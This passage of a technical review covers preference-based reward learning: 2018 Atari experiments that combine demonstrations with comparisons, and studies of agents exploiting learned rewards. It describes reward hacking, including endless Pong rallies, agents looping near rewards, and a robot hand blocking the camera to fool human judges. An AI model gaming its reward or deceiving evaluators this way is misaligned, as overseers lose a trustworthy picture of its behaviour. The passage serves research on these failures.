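This test was harsher than the conditions the 2017 method allows for, because the method assumes that 10% of answers are random, which makes only 5% wrong. The version in *B-Pref* also left out the allowance for random answers and used the plain Bradley–Terry formula. Christiano and colleagues did not report how often their contractors were wrong, so it is unclear which error rate is more realistic. But the result does show that we can't assume a method that succeeds with a perfect oracle will also succeed with people.

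### Goals that a short clip cannot show

In all the benchmark tasks, most of what matters is visible within two seconds, such as a ship exploding, a ball getting past a paddle or a robot moving to the right. For goals of this kind, the experiments provide good evidence that a few hundred to a few thousand comparisons can replace a hand-written reward.

The 2017 results don't extend to goals that depend on events far apart in time. For example, a household robot might be supposed to water a plant once a day. A clip of the robot watering the plant looks right whether it is the first watering that day or the fifth, so a person comparing clips can't teach the robot when to stop. The 2017 reward model has no memory, so it could not learn the once-a-day rule either.

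A reward model with memory would solve only part of the problem, since people would still have to watch longer clips. If each clip lasted ten minutes, watching 5,000 pairs at normal speed would take nearly 1,700 hours and cost about $12,000 at the minimum wage. Reducing the number of comparisons would then matter a great deal.

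## Adding expert demonstrations to comparisons in nine Atari games (2018)

The 2017 Atari agents started from random play, and people had to teach them everything by comparing clips. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues at DeepMind and OpenAI, three of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, let the agent copy recordings of a person playing before it learned from comparisons.

The expert demonstrations were meant to solve two problems. The first was that clips from an agent early in training give people little to judge. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a labyrinth where points are rare. An agent that presses buttons at random almost never scores, so in most pairs nothing useful happens in either clip. The synthetic oracle labels these pairs as ties, and a reward model trained only on ties can't learn to value one situation above another.

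The other problem was that comparisons carry little information, and Ibarz and colleagues estimated it at a few hundred bits per person per hour. Their labelers made about 750 comparisons an hour. Leaving ties aside, a choice between two clips carries at most one bit, so 6,800 comparisons carry at most 6,800 bits. A demonstration records one of 18 joystick actions 15 times a second, or up to 225,000 bits an hour. Most of that is redundant, because a player's next move is usually easy to guess from the last one, but demonstrations still carry much more information per hour than comparisons.

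### From a recorded game to a trained agent

The recordings came from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017), for which an expert game tester played dozens of Atari games. Each of the nine games in the 2018 experiment had between three and nine recorded plays.

Training went as follows:

1. The agent learned to copy the demonstrations.
2. It played the game, and a program cut random pairs of 25-step clips (1.7 seconds) from its play.
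3. The oracle or a person compared the first 500 pairs.
4. The reward model trained on these answers.
5. The agent trained on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the reward model.
6. The agent then went through 500 rounds of practice. In each round it played 100,000 steps with a fixed reward model, the oracle or a person compared some of the new clips, and the reward model trained on all the answers so far.

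The agent trained on the demonstrations twice because its algorithm learns from rewards as well as from the demonstrator's actions. During the first pass, the reward model was untrained and produced small random numbers, but without that pass the first clips would have shown random play.

The 500 rounds add up to 50 million steps, as in 2017. The oracle answered after every round, but people answered only about every six hours, or every 12 rounds (1.2 million steps). At that pace, a full run with people took about ten days.

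Ibarz and colleagues also simplified the 2017 method. They used one reward model instead of three and chose pairs of clips at random, because choosing them by disagreement had not helped and slowed training. They kept every comparison, whereas the 2017 Atari reward model trained only on the latest 3,000.

### Learning from rewards and from the expert's moves

The agent learned with deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which Hester and colleagues had developed for games with a known score. DQfD extends DQN, which estimates a value called Q for each action: the future reward if the agent takes that action and then plays as well as it can. The agent normally takes the action with the highest Q, but makes a small share of its moves at random to keep exploring.

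Training minimizes a sum of three terms:

loss = Q-learning loss + λ₂ × margin loss + λ₃ × weight penalty

The constants λ₂ and λ₃ set how much the last two terms count. The weight penalty guards against overfitting, as in the reward model.

The Q-learning loss makes the estimates consistent from one step to the next. An action's Q should equal the reward it brings plus 0.99 times the best Q at the next step. If the reward model predicts 0.05 for a step and the best Q after it is 2.00, the target is 0.05 + 0.99 × 2.00 = 2.03. A network estimate of 1.80 would be 0.23 too low, and training would raise it. DQfD also applies this rule across several steps at once, so a reward affects the estimates for earlier moves sooner.

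The margin loss makes the agent prefer what the expert did:

margin loss = max over a [Q(a) + m(a)] − Q(expert's action)

Here m(a) is 0 for the expert's action and 1 for every other action. Suppose the expert fired, and the network gives 2.0 to firing, 1.5 to moving left and 0.4 to moving right. After adding the margin, the values are 2.0, 2.5 and 1.4. The largest is 2.5, so the loss is 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5. The loss becomes zero once the network's value for firing is at least 1 higher than its value for every other action.

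Hester and colleagues explain why the agent needs both losses. The expert tried only one action in each situation, so the recordings contain no evidence about the other actions, and the network's estimates for them are arbitrary. Q-learning updates each estimate using the highest estimate for the next step. Without the margin loss, arbitrary estimates that happen to be too high would spread to earlier steps. With only the margin loss, the agent could copy the expert, but its Q values would not be consistent estimates of future reward, and it could not improve on them through practice.

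In tests on 42 games using the true score, DQfD outperformed its best demonstration in 14, while an agent that only imitated did worse than the demonstrator in every game. The same algorithm without demonstrations needed an average of 83 million steps to catch up with DQfD.

DQfD replays stored experience many times, so it could learn from outdated rewards once the reward model had changed. Ibarz and colleagues therefore stored the agent's steps without rewards and used the current reward model to compute a reward each time they replayed a step.

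The agent keeps the demonstrations and applies the margin loss to them throughout training. The margin is also 20 times the standard deviation of the rewards predicted from comparisons, which is 0.05 per step. In situations like those in the recordings, another action may therefore need a large or lasting advantage in predicted reward before the agent chooses it over the expert's. Brown and colleagues blame the margin loss for agents often performing much worse than their demonstrator.

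### Comparisons that nobody has to make

In some runs, Ibarz and colleagues also used the demonstrations to train the reward model. They paired each of the 1,000 clips in the agent's first 500 pairs with a random clip from the demonstrations and automatically labeled the demonstration as better. This added 1,000 comparisons that no person had to label.

The method automatically labels human play as preferable only when comparing it with the agent's play before any practice. This is reasonable at that stage, although individual labels can be wrong, because a random 1.7 seconds of an expert's game may show the expert waiting for an obstacle to pass. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) overstates the assumption by describing human play as always preferable to the agent's.

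### Four setups, nine games

The experiment compared four ways of training an agent:

- imitation of the demonstrations, with no comparisons and no practice
- comparisons alone, as in 2017 but with DQN
- demonstrations and comparisons
- demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels

The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, including 500 at the start. Shorter schedules had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133, with proportionally smaller initial batches. Ibarz and colleagues ran each setup three times per game with the synthetic oracle.

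Six of the games came from the 2017 set. The researchers left out Space Invaders because they had no demonstrations of it, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are very hard to explore without help.

The table compares four scores for each game: the tester's average, imitation alone as measured by Hester and colleagues, the agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained with 6,800 synthetic comparisons and automatic labels, and DQfD trained on the true score.

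| Game | Tester's average | Imitation | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 366 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 3.5 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | −20.4 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
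| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 500 | 12,400 |

The last two columns are only roughly comparable. Hester and colleagues reported each agent's best stretch of three million steps, and their agents received a reward at every step, while the other agents learned from judgments on at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7% of their experience. The other agents still reached about 60% to 80% of the true-reward score in BeamRider, Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge and Q\*bert, and exceeded it in Pong and Private Eye.

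Ibarz and colleagues give inconsistent counts of the games in which their method beat imitation. They report seven in the abstract and eight in the results section, where the only exception is Private Eye. They also report there that the method won six games in every condition, even with the least feedback. In the discussion, they write that about 1,000 comparisons were enough to win in seven. The counts probably refer to different feedback schedules, with seven wins on the shortest and eight with more comparisons. None of them seems to include the Private Eye results with automatic labels. With those included, the learned-reward agents beat Hester and colleagues' imitation scores in all nine games.

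Imitation alone was easy to beat in most of the games. The imitating agent scored 3.5 in Breakout and barely won a point in Pong, because it had only a few recorded games to copy and no way to recover from its own mistakes. The exception was Private Eye, where imitation alone did slightly better than DQfD with the true score.

### What "superhuman" meant

The abstract also claims "strictly superhuman performance on 2 games", Pong and Enduro. The human baseline is the game tester, who scored between −12 and 0 in three recorded games of Pong. The agent's score of 19 out of a possible 21 is far better, but many people could also have beaten this tester.

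Breakout seems to qualify too, since the agent's score of 85 is above both the tester's average of 38 and the tester's best of 79. Ibarz and colleagues don't explain why they left it out. Perhaps they did not consider the lead reliable, because results in Breakout varied a lot between runs, depending on whether the agent discovered that it could tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball around behind it.

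Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, criticize such claims in general. Atari researchers usually rate agents on a scale where random play is 0% and a standard set of human scores is 100%. On this scale, the median world record across 58 games is about 4,400%. The tester in the 2018 experiment is a different human baseline, but the same objection applies.

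They also point out that a good agent never loses at Enduro, so its score mostly depends on how long it is allowed to play. The tester's games lasted about nine minutes on average. The agent's score of 1,200 shows that it could keep going longer or drive faster than the tester, but doesn't show how it would do against a skilled player.

The results in Pong and Enduro show that an agent can outperform the person whose play it started from, even though it never sees the score. Perfect imitation would only have matched that person's play.

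### Where demonstrations helped

Demonstrations made the biggest difference in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. With comparisons alone, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and more comparisons did not improve their performance in Hero. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations did better on the shortest schedule than an agent without them did on the full schedule.

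A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single recorded game, improved the agents' results significantly, and half worked about as well as the full set.

Automatic labels helped further in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They were essential in Private Eye, where comparisons without them seriously damaged an agent that had started out imitating well. This is probably because nearly all early comparisons in such a game are ties, so the reward model learns very little, and an agent that follows it loses its good play without gaining anything. Automatic labels avoid this problem because they are never ties. They hurt in Breakout because the tester never tunneled behind the wall.

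In the other games, demonstrations made no significant difference or did harm. How much they help also depends on the learning algorithm, as the scores without demonstrations suggest. Ibarz and colleagues set their DQN agents beside the 2017 agents, all trained by the oracle:

| Game | DQN, 6,800 comparisons | DQN, 3,400 | 2017 agent, 5,500 | 2017 agent, 3,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
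| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

The 2018 paper calls the 2017 algorithm A3C, though the 2017 paper names A2C, a close relative. Neither the 2017 algorithm nor DQN is better in every game. DQN learned Enduro, where the earlier agents scored nothing with the oracle, but the earlier agents did much better in BeamRider.

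In Q\*bert, the 2017 agent scored 13,000 without any demonstrations, almost as much as the 14,000 that DQfD reached with demonstrations, automatic labels and more comparisons. The large gain from demonstrations in that game may therefore partly make up for a weakness of DQN. The evidence for demonstrations is more convincing in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent without them rarely finds any reward to learn from, though nobody tested the 2017 algorithm on those two games with comparisons alone.

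### Enduro and Seaquest

In Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse. It scored 1,600 with comparisons alone and 1,200 with demonstrations and automatic labels. Extra comparisons raised the score only when there were no demonstrations.

The tester was a mediocre driver in Enduro, and the margin loss kept pulling the agent back toward the tester's moves. Ibarz and colleagues tried to fix this by phasing out the margin loss during training. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, because agents there still needed the expert's guidance late in training.

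Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Ibarz and colleagues questioned why the agent keeps the demonstrations permanently when they may be poor. Rohin Shah made a similar point in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He was surprised that the method favors demonstrations over comparisons when the two conflict, since people are probably more reliable at judging play than at playing. He suggested that an agent should rely on demonstrations as far as possible, but detect conflicts and follow the comparisons in those cases. This would suit Enduro but could backfire in Private Eye, where the comparisons misled the agent.

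The agents failed in Seaquest for different reasons. No agent in any setup learned to bring the submarine up for air. DQfD scored 12,400 with the true reward and 500 with the learned one.

One cause was that the test, as in 2017, replaced the end of a game with a small penalty. An agent that stays under water runs out of air and receives this penalty, but it gains extra time for shooting, which is worth more, so staying down was the right choice given the reward it was learning from.

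The other cause was that comparisons don't convey the size of a reward. Rescuing a full load of divers earns far more than shooting an enemy, but a clip worth 100 points and a clip worth 11 get the same label when compared with a clip worth 10. The reward model can learn the difference only if it is also trained on comparisons in which the 100-point clip beats clips of intermediate value, and those comparisons may never come up.

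### Hours of labeling and minutes of play

A person making 750 comparisons an hour needs about nine hours for the full schedule and about an hour and a half for the shortest. Demonstrations take much less time. The longest set of recordings, for Q\*bert, contains 75,472 steps, or 84 minutes of play at 15 steps a second. The recordings for Montezuma's Revenge last 20 minutes and those for Private Eye last 12.

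In Q\*bert, a DQN agent learned more from 84 minutes of expert demonstrations and 90 minutes of comparisons than from nine hours of comparisons alone. Across all nine games, Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

This estimate treats an hour of demonstrating as equal to an hour of comparing. The demonstrations came from an expert who could score 33,000 in Montezuma's Revenge, while contractors with no special skill could make the comparisons. For a task that hardly anyone can perform, the hours needed to find and record an expert may outweigh the savings.

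One NeurIPS reviewer asked whether people's time would be better spent on more demonstrations instead of comparisons. The experiment did not test this directly, but half the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them. More games by the same player would therefore probably have added little, at least for agents that also learn from comparisons.

Ibarz and colleagues tried several other ways to get more out of the same human effort, mostly without success:

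- They had annotators compare pairs of demonstration clips, which did not change the results.
- They let the policy and the reward model share part of their networks, since both have to learn to interpret the same screen. This made training unstable.
- They started the reward model from a network that had already learned to recognize objects in photographs. It then needed slightly fewer comparisons in a few games.
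- They used the millions of frames that nobody had judged as additional training data for the reward model, with a technique that works well for image recognition. It brought little improvement and more instability.

They also discovered by accident that the imitation was fragile. At one point, the black patch over the score was in a slightly different place in the demonstrations than in the agent's own games. In the games that depend most on demonstrations, this reduced the agent's score to zero. Adding noise to make the agent less sensitive hurt performance significantly. A robot that learns from recordings of a person will see much larger differences, so the method would need a better solution outside Atari.

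### When people gave the answers

All the scores so far come from the synthetic oracle. Ibarz and colleagues also had contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning make 6,800 or 3,400 comparisons per game. The agents trained on these comparisons also had demonstrations, but no automatic labels. In most games, they did about as well as with the oracle. They did better in BeamRider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. As in 2017, each result comes from a single run.

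The 2017 paper gave no error rate for people's answers. In 2018, people gave the wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time, so the real rate seems to have been at or above the 5% that the method allows for. But if the researchers counted every answer that contradicted the score as wrong, some of these errors were deliberate choices.

To see how much mistakes matter, they made the oracle give wrong answers at different rates. Errors at the rates they had observed in people had little effect in most games but considerably reduced performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Rewards in that game are so rare that few comparisons are informative, so each wrong answer matters more.

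Mistakes can't explain the poor results in Pong and Breakout. In those games, people cared more about hitting the ball than about winning points. The reward model learned this, and the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart offered an easy hit. In Pong, this meant giving away a point to get the reward for returning the ball.

In Montezuma's Revenge, people judged clips worse when the character died, although the game's score does not punish death. An agent trained to avoid death does best by staying away from danger, so the agent became passive.

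The researchers had expected people to have an advantage over the oracle in games that are hard to explore. A person can prefer a clip because the character is heading toward a key, even if neither clip contains any points. The labels showed that people did try to encourage exploration this way, but the agent got stuck in what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", repeating fruitless behavior that the reward model valued. For example, if people reward walking toward a door, an agent can keep earning that reward by walking up to the door, turning back and approaching it again.

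The same habit had helped in the 2017 experiment with Enduro, where contractors gave credit for catching up with other cars. The difference may be that an agent that keeps catching up with cars will eventually pass some, while approaching a door in a labyrinth achieves nothing unless the agent goes through it. Whether such hints help therefore depends on the game, and the person giving them can't easily tell in advance.

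One NeurIPS reviewer's main reservation was about the results with people. The reviewer feared that the oracle might just be passing the game's score to the agent in a different form, which is a fair description of the oracle runs. Those runs show how well the method works when the answers match the goal. The three failures show what can happen when the answers and the goal differ.

### Comparing the learned reward with the score

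To find out whether unsuccessful agents had a wrong reward model or were just bad at maximizing a correct one, Ibarz and colleagues plotted the rewards predicted by the final reward models against the true rewards, summing both over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. The points for a perfect reward model would all lie on a straight line.

Reward models trained by the oracle came reasonably close in most games, especially over 1,000 steps. But the researchers plotted only the most successful of the three oracle runs, whereas there was only one run with people.

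In Q\*bert, the reward model trained on human feedback did not distinguish between recoloring one block and recoloring two over 25 steps, while the model trained on the oracle's feedback did. Over 1,000 steps, both matched the score well. People had apparently taught the agent that recoloring blocks is good without counting the blocks, which was enough to match the score over the longer span. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, the reward models trained on human feedback failed to match the score, which fits the agents' poor results there.

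The researchers checked how well the reward models predicted the oracle's answers. Ties limit how small the average loss can get, because even the best possible prediction for a tie has a loss of 0.693. In BeamRider, Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the loss was fairly close to this limit. In Enduro it was more than four times as large, so Enduro's reward model appeared to be the worst trained.

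Yet the Enduro agent played well. Points in that game accumulate with speed, so two nearly identical clips often differ by a single point, and the oracle then prefers one even though hardly anyone could tell which was better. The reward model missed these fine distinctions but learned that crashes are bad, which was enough to train the agent. Matthew Rahtz had found with his own reproduction that a reward model can predict comparisons accurately and still fail to train an agent. Enduro is the opposite case, so how well a reward model fits the comparisons does not reliably predict how well the agent will play.

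## How agents exploited learned rewards

The Enduro agent played well even though its reward model made many small errors. Errors do more harm when the model overrates some behavior, because training pushes the agent toward that behavior. OpenAI and DeepMind encountered this problem several times in 2017 and 2018, with different causes.

### Endless rallies in Pong

In the 2017 ablation study, Christiano and colleagues trained some agents on reward models that had learned only from comparisons made at the start of training. For Atari, these were 5,000 synthetic comparisons of random play. In Pong, the agents sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. They kept returning the ball in the same endlessly repeating sequence of shots.

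A random player misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so the comparisons taught the reward model that letting the ball past is bad but gave it few examples of the ball getting past the opponent. Once the agent could return the ball, it reached situations that were almost absent from the model's training data, and the model had little basis for scoring a winning shot above an ordinary return.

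Suppose such a model predicts −1 for a lost point and 0 for everything else. An endless rally then earns 0, the most an agent can get. Winning a point also earns 0, so the agent has no reason to risk a difficult shot. Nothing interrupts the rally either, because the researchers had removed episode endings.

This is a mild case of exploitation. The agent plays better than a random one, which loses nearly every point, but its score stops improving. Comparisons made during training would help because a half-trained agent wins some rallies, and a clip of a winning shot would rank above one of an ordinary return. These comparisons might come too late for an agent that already repeats one perfect rally, since all its clips would tie.

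### A grasp that fooled the person

In its 2017 announcement, OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the people judging the clips into thinking it was holding the object.

The reward model in this case may have accurately predicted the evaluators' judgments. Those judgments were wrong, so more comparisons from the same camera would have made matters worse. When an evaluator compares a fake grasp with an obvious miss, the fake grasp wins, and its predicted reward goes up. When the evaluator compares it with a real grasp, the two look alike, so the evaluator calls a tie or guesses. The model then learns to reward both about equally, and the agent learns whichever is easier.

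OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. The announcement does not explain how the researchers discovered that the grasps were fake.

### Training a new agent on a frozen reward model

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues tested what happens when feedback stops. For each of their nine Atari games, they took the reward model from the most successful run that used the full schedule of comparisons, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

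A new agent trained with a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with online feedback, even though a finished model should make learning easier because the agent doesn't have to wait for it to improve. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agent did much worse. In the published curves, which show one run for each of these games, the predicted reward climbs while the score collapses.

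The paper refers to "undesired loopholes" in the reward function and links to videos, but doesn't describe in words what the agents did. It suggests that one cause was imprecise timing in the models' rewards, which made them match the score less well over 25 steps than over 1,000.

Suppose a character in a hypothetical game earns points by touching a key. Comparisons of whole clips don't show which step earned the points, so the reward model may give 0.1 for each of the last ten steps, including the contact, instead of 1 for the contact itself. The difference is harmless in normal play because a character that gets this close nearly always touches the key. But an agent that maximizes predicted reward can stop one step short, having collected 0.9, then back away and approach again. Touching the key earns a total of 1 and ends the opportunity to repeat this, whereas ten approaches earn 9 in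 predicted reward while the game score stays at zero.

Online feedback from the oracle would correct this mistake. If the agent starts loitering near the key, some of the new clips will show it. These clips score no points, so the oracle labels them ties with clips in which nothing happens, and training on these ties removes the unearned reward. When the reward model is frozen, no new feedback corrects the errors that the new agent learns to exploit.

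### Does online feedback prevent exploitation?

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. They concluded that keeping a person in the training loop is "effective in preventing reward hacking in Atari games". Their experiment is good evidence that freezing a reward model is risky, but weaker evidence that online feedback makes training safe.

The frozen reward models, and most of the runs they were compared with, learned from a synthetic oracle, whose answers were based on the true reward rather than on how the behavior looked. When people gave the answers, the Pong agent still learned to give away points for easy returns, and other agents got stuck in "reward pits", even though people kept giving feedback during training. These agents were doing what people had encouraged, but they pursued predicted reward at the expense of the score.

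The faults in these games were also easy to see. A person watching a character walk up to a key and turn back can tell that it has not taken the key. The fake grasp was harder to detect because the fault wasn't visible from the camera.

Online feedback can also miss rare behavior. If the researchers followed their planned schedule, the oracle was comparing only about five pairs of clips per 100,000 steps by the end of training. Those clips cover 250 steps, or 0.25% of what the agent did. A loophole that takes up half the agent's time would quickly appear in the clips, but one that takes up 1% would appear only about once per million steps.

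Finally, the claim is only about *persistent* exploitation. During online training, Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score drop for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when some of the answers were wrong. A temporary lapse does no harm in an Atari game, but a physical robot might break something before anyone compares the clips.

### Accurate reward models that teach the wrong thing

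Tien, He and colleagues studied these failures systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), using three simulated tasks: moving a robot arm's tip to a target (Reacher), feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching a person's itch.

For each task, the researchers took an agent that already performed well and replaced between 0% and 100% of its actions with random ones, producing 324 attempts of varying quality. A program then compared every pair by true reward, making 52,326 comparisons. They trained a reward model on these comparisons, froze it and used it to train new agents.

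| | Reacher | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | 97% | 98% | 93% |
| Success of agents trained on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success of agents trained on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| Predicted reward of the first group | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Predicted reward of the second group | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that, in every task, the reward model gave a higher total to the agents that did worse. Their poor performance therefore came from maximizing the wrong reward, not from a failure of the learning algorithm.

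In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a smaller signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, instead of a smaller distance. The two are equal while the spoon is in front of the face. Once the spoon passes the mouth, the signed difference becomes negative and keeps falling, so the robot got more predicted reward by moving the spoon behind the person's head.

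In Reacher, the agent folded up the arm and spun it. Speed was weakly correlated with reward in the recorded attempts, so the reward model gave speed a small positive weight. The model had correctly ranked attempts with a folded arm below attempts that reached the target, but the agent still earned a large reward by spinning the arm far faster than it had moved in any recorded attempt.

Tien and colleagues then tested what makes this worse. They first removed distractor features, which are inputs that don't affect the true reward. In Reacher, these include the joint angles and how fast the joints turn. Performance improved almost in proportion to the number of distractors removed. It did not improve in the feeding task, because the signed difference is calculated from positions that do matter.

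They also added several kinds of noise to the comparisons. In one version, the program chose between attempts with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, so it sometimes preferred the worse one. Fewer than 3% of its answers were wrong as a result, and the reward model was at least as accurate on new comparisons as without noise, but the agents did far worse. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons produced worse agents than models with 98.5% accuracy that had learned from less data.

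The third change was to hide data about the food from the reward model. The program still compared feeding attempts by whether the food reached the mouth. Agents trained on this model succeeded in 4% of attempts, because they brought the spoon to the mouth after spilling its contents. Agents trained on the true reward succeeded in 99%, although they could not see the food either. The missing information was therefore needed to learn the reward but not to do the task. With full information, the learned reward led to 97% success, much higher than the 60% in the main experiment, so the results for this task seem to depend heavily on the details of the setup.

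Results were better on one task, Half-Cheetah. The reward model scored the worse agent higher after training on 780 comparisons, but was roughly right after training on 7,140 or more. Tien and colleagues point out that the true reward there depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model receives directly as an input. The same is true of several of the 2017 robot tasks, which may be one reason a few hundred comparisons were enough for them.

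The researchers also tried two remedies. The first penalized the agent for leaving the range of situations covered by the comparisons. They trained a second network to recognize unfamiliar situations and subtracted its estimate from the reward. This made the results worse, apparently because the agent exploited the penalty as well.

The second remedy was online feedback. Starting with the existing reward model and agent, the researchers recorded ten new attempts by the agent, had the program compare them with each other and with the old attempts, and continued training on all the comparisons. They repeated this 50 times. The reward model remained accurate on test comparisons, but the agent still performed badly.

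This is the most direct evidence against the 2018 claim, since the program's answers were correct and covered the agent's latest behavior. But Tien and colleagues call it a preliminary exploration. They also started with a misleading reward model and an agent that was already exploiting it. In the Atari experiments, feedback began before the agent had learned to maximize anything, and exploitation may be easier to prevent than to correct.

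### When the data contain few failures

An accurate reward model can be misleading if the comparisons don't separate the real goal from something that usually accompanies it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) introduces a set of small grid worlds to study this. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples when the agent moves and becomes still when it stops. In most recorded attempts, the agent walks straight to the goal and stops, so still water usually coincides with success. A reward model may then reward still water, which the agent can achieve by stopping anywhere.

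Bad attempts would expose the mistake, but the researchers limited them to 10% of the data. They argue that real datasets also contain few failures when failures are expensive. The reward model was frozen while the agent learned from it, so the agent's own bad attempts could not be added to the model's training data.

One remedy is to sort attempts into a single ranked list. If a person places a new attempt between the fourth and the fifth, the program can infer how it compares with every other attempt on the list without asking again. The program also picks the attempts whose rank should reveal most about the reward model's weights. In a test with 25 runs of each method, the standard method failed six times and the new one twice, which is only weak evidence of an improvement (p = 0.08). The standard method needed ten times as many comparisons to give equally consistent results.

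*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tries to save comparisons in a different way. It starts with a hand-written reward and uses people's preferences only to learn a correction. A flawed reward may be wrong in just a few situations, and the method looks for those. One variant is proven to learn about as efficiently as earlier methods, but only in small environments where the true reward is a weighted sum of known features.

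### Robots in 2026

Researchers now often train robots with large reward models that take camera images and a written instruction as input. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that such a model can make a robot both better at its task and more prone to a particular kind of failure. A simulated robot arm was trained to open the middle one of several drawers, using a frozen reward model called Robometer. Its success rate rose by 10 percentage points, from 17%, but the rate of failures in which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 11 points, from 14%. When the researchers rewarded actual success instead, the success rate rose by 14 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly increased.

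The result also held on a physical robot arm. The robot opened the wrong drawer in 8% of attempts before either kind of training, 24% after training on Robometer, and 10% after training on actual success. Each kind of training was tested with 120 attempts.

The usual checks would have missed this. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but most failures were easy to recognize because the robot achieved very little. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, the success scored higher only 54% of the time, close to chance. Training favors higher-scoring attempts, so it replaced the attempts that achieved little with both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

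Luo and colleagues used this explanation to predict exploitation before training. A type of failure should become more common if it scores higher than the attempts it would replace. On a task in which the robot had to stack a particular cube, they predicted which of three cube arrangements would lead to exploitation. The share of attempts in which the robot stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not rise in the other two.

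Like the white lines of 2017, their fix changes the picture rather than the number of judgments. They redrew each recorded attempt with every object the instruction didn't mention in its starting position, then had Robometer score the new pictures. Opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress, and the increase in wrong-drawer failures nearly disappeared. This works only for faults that involve moving the wrong object, and it requires a way to redraw the scene.

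Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, showed that an agent can exploit a reward model without being trained on it. Their simulated robots use a planner, which tries 256 variations of a plan in simulation at every step and favors those with the highest predicted reward. The researchers compared 300 pairs of clips of an arm opening a drawer, without knowing the true rewards. When they saw a difference, they chose the better clip 98% of the time, and the resulting reward model was 97% accurate on held-out comparisons. A policy that imitated demonstrations opened the drawer in all ten runs. When the planner started from that policy's plans and searched hard for high predicted reward, it failed in all 20 runs, with the arm pulling about 10 centimeters short of the handle.

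The problem seems to have come from the 55 pairs that the human judge could not tell apart. A planner mostly chooses between nearly identical plans, so the learned reward has to rank such pairs correctly. When the researchers ranked all 300 pairs by true reward instead, the arm opened the drawer in six of ten runs.

Bakshi and Bose also derive a limit on how much a planner can lose:

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ × s

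The gain is the improvement over picking a plan at random, σ measures how much the reward model's error varies among the plans, and s measures how strongly the planner favors some of them. If the planner averages the best k of N plans, s is √(N/k − 1).

Suppose the predicted rewards of 256 plans follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. The best plan is typically about 2.8 above the mean, and s is √255, or about 16. The guaranteed gain is 2.8 − 0.5 × 16 = −5.2, so choosing that plan could do great harm. The best 64 plans average about 1.3 above the mean, and s is only 1.7, so the guaranteed gain is about 0.4. This is a worst case, and real losses are usually much smaller. But it shows why a gentler search can be safer with the same reward model, and why the error that matters is the model's error on the plans the planner is considering.

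Held-out accuracy doesn't measure that error, because the held-out clips come from the same source as the training clips. Collecting half of the 500 synthetic comparisons on the planner's own behavior helped most. Hard search then opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, compared with 11 of 20 when all the comparisons came from earlier recordings. It succeeded in all 10 when the researchers also subtracted a penalty wherever five reward models disagreed.

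These results support the 2018 advice to keep collecting feedback on what the agent is currently doing, but not the conclusion that doing so prevents exploitation. The feedback also has to come from someone who can see the fault. Bakshi and Bose tested a rule that sets how hard the planner searches by checking the reward model against 100 new comparisons of the planner's own plans. When the person whose answers had trained the model also made the new comparisons, the rule let the planner search too hard, and the drawer opened in only five of ten runs. With the other researcher's comparisons, it opened in all ten because the planner hardly searched at all. Correcting for the many ties also raised the first person's result to ten out of ten, but such a correction cannot reveal a mistake that the person makes both when training the model and when checking it.

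## Learning from ranked poor demonstrations: T-REX (2019)

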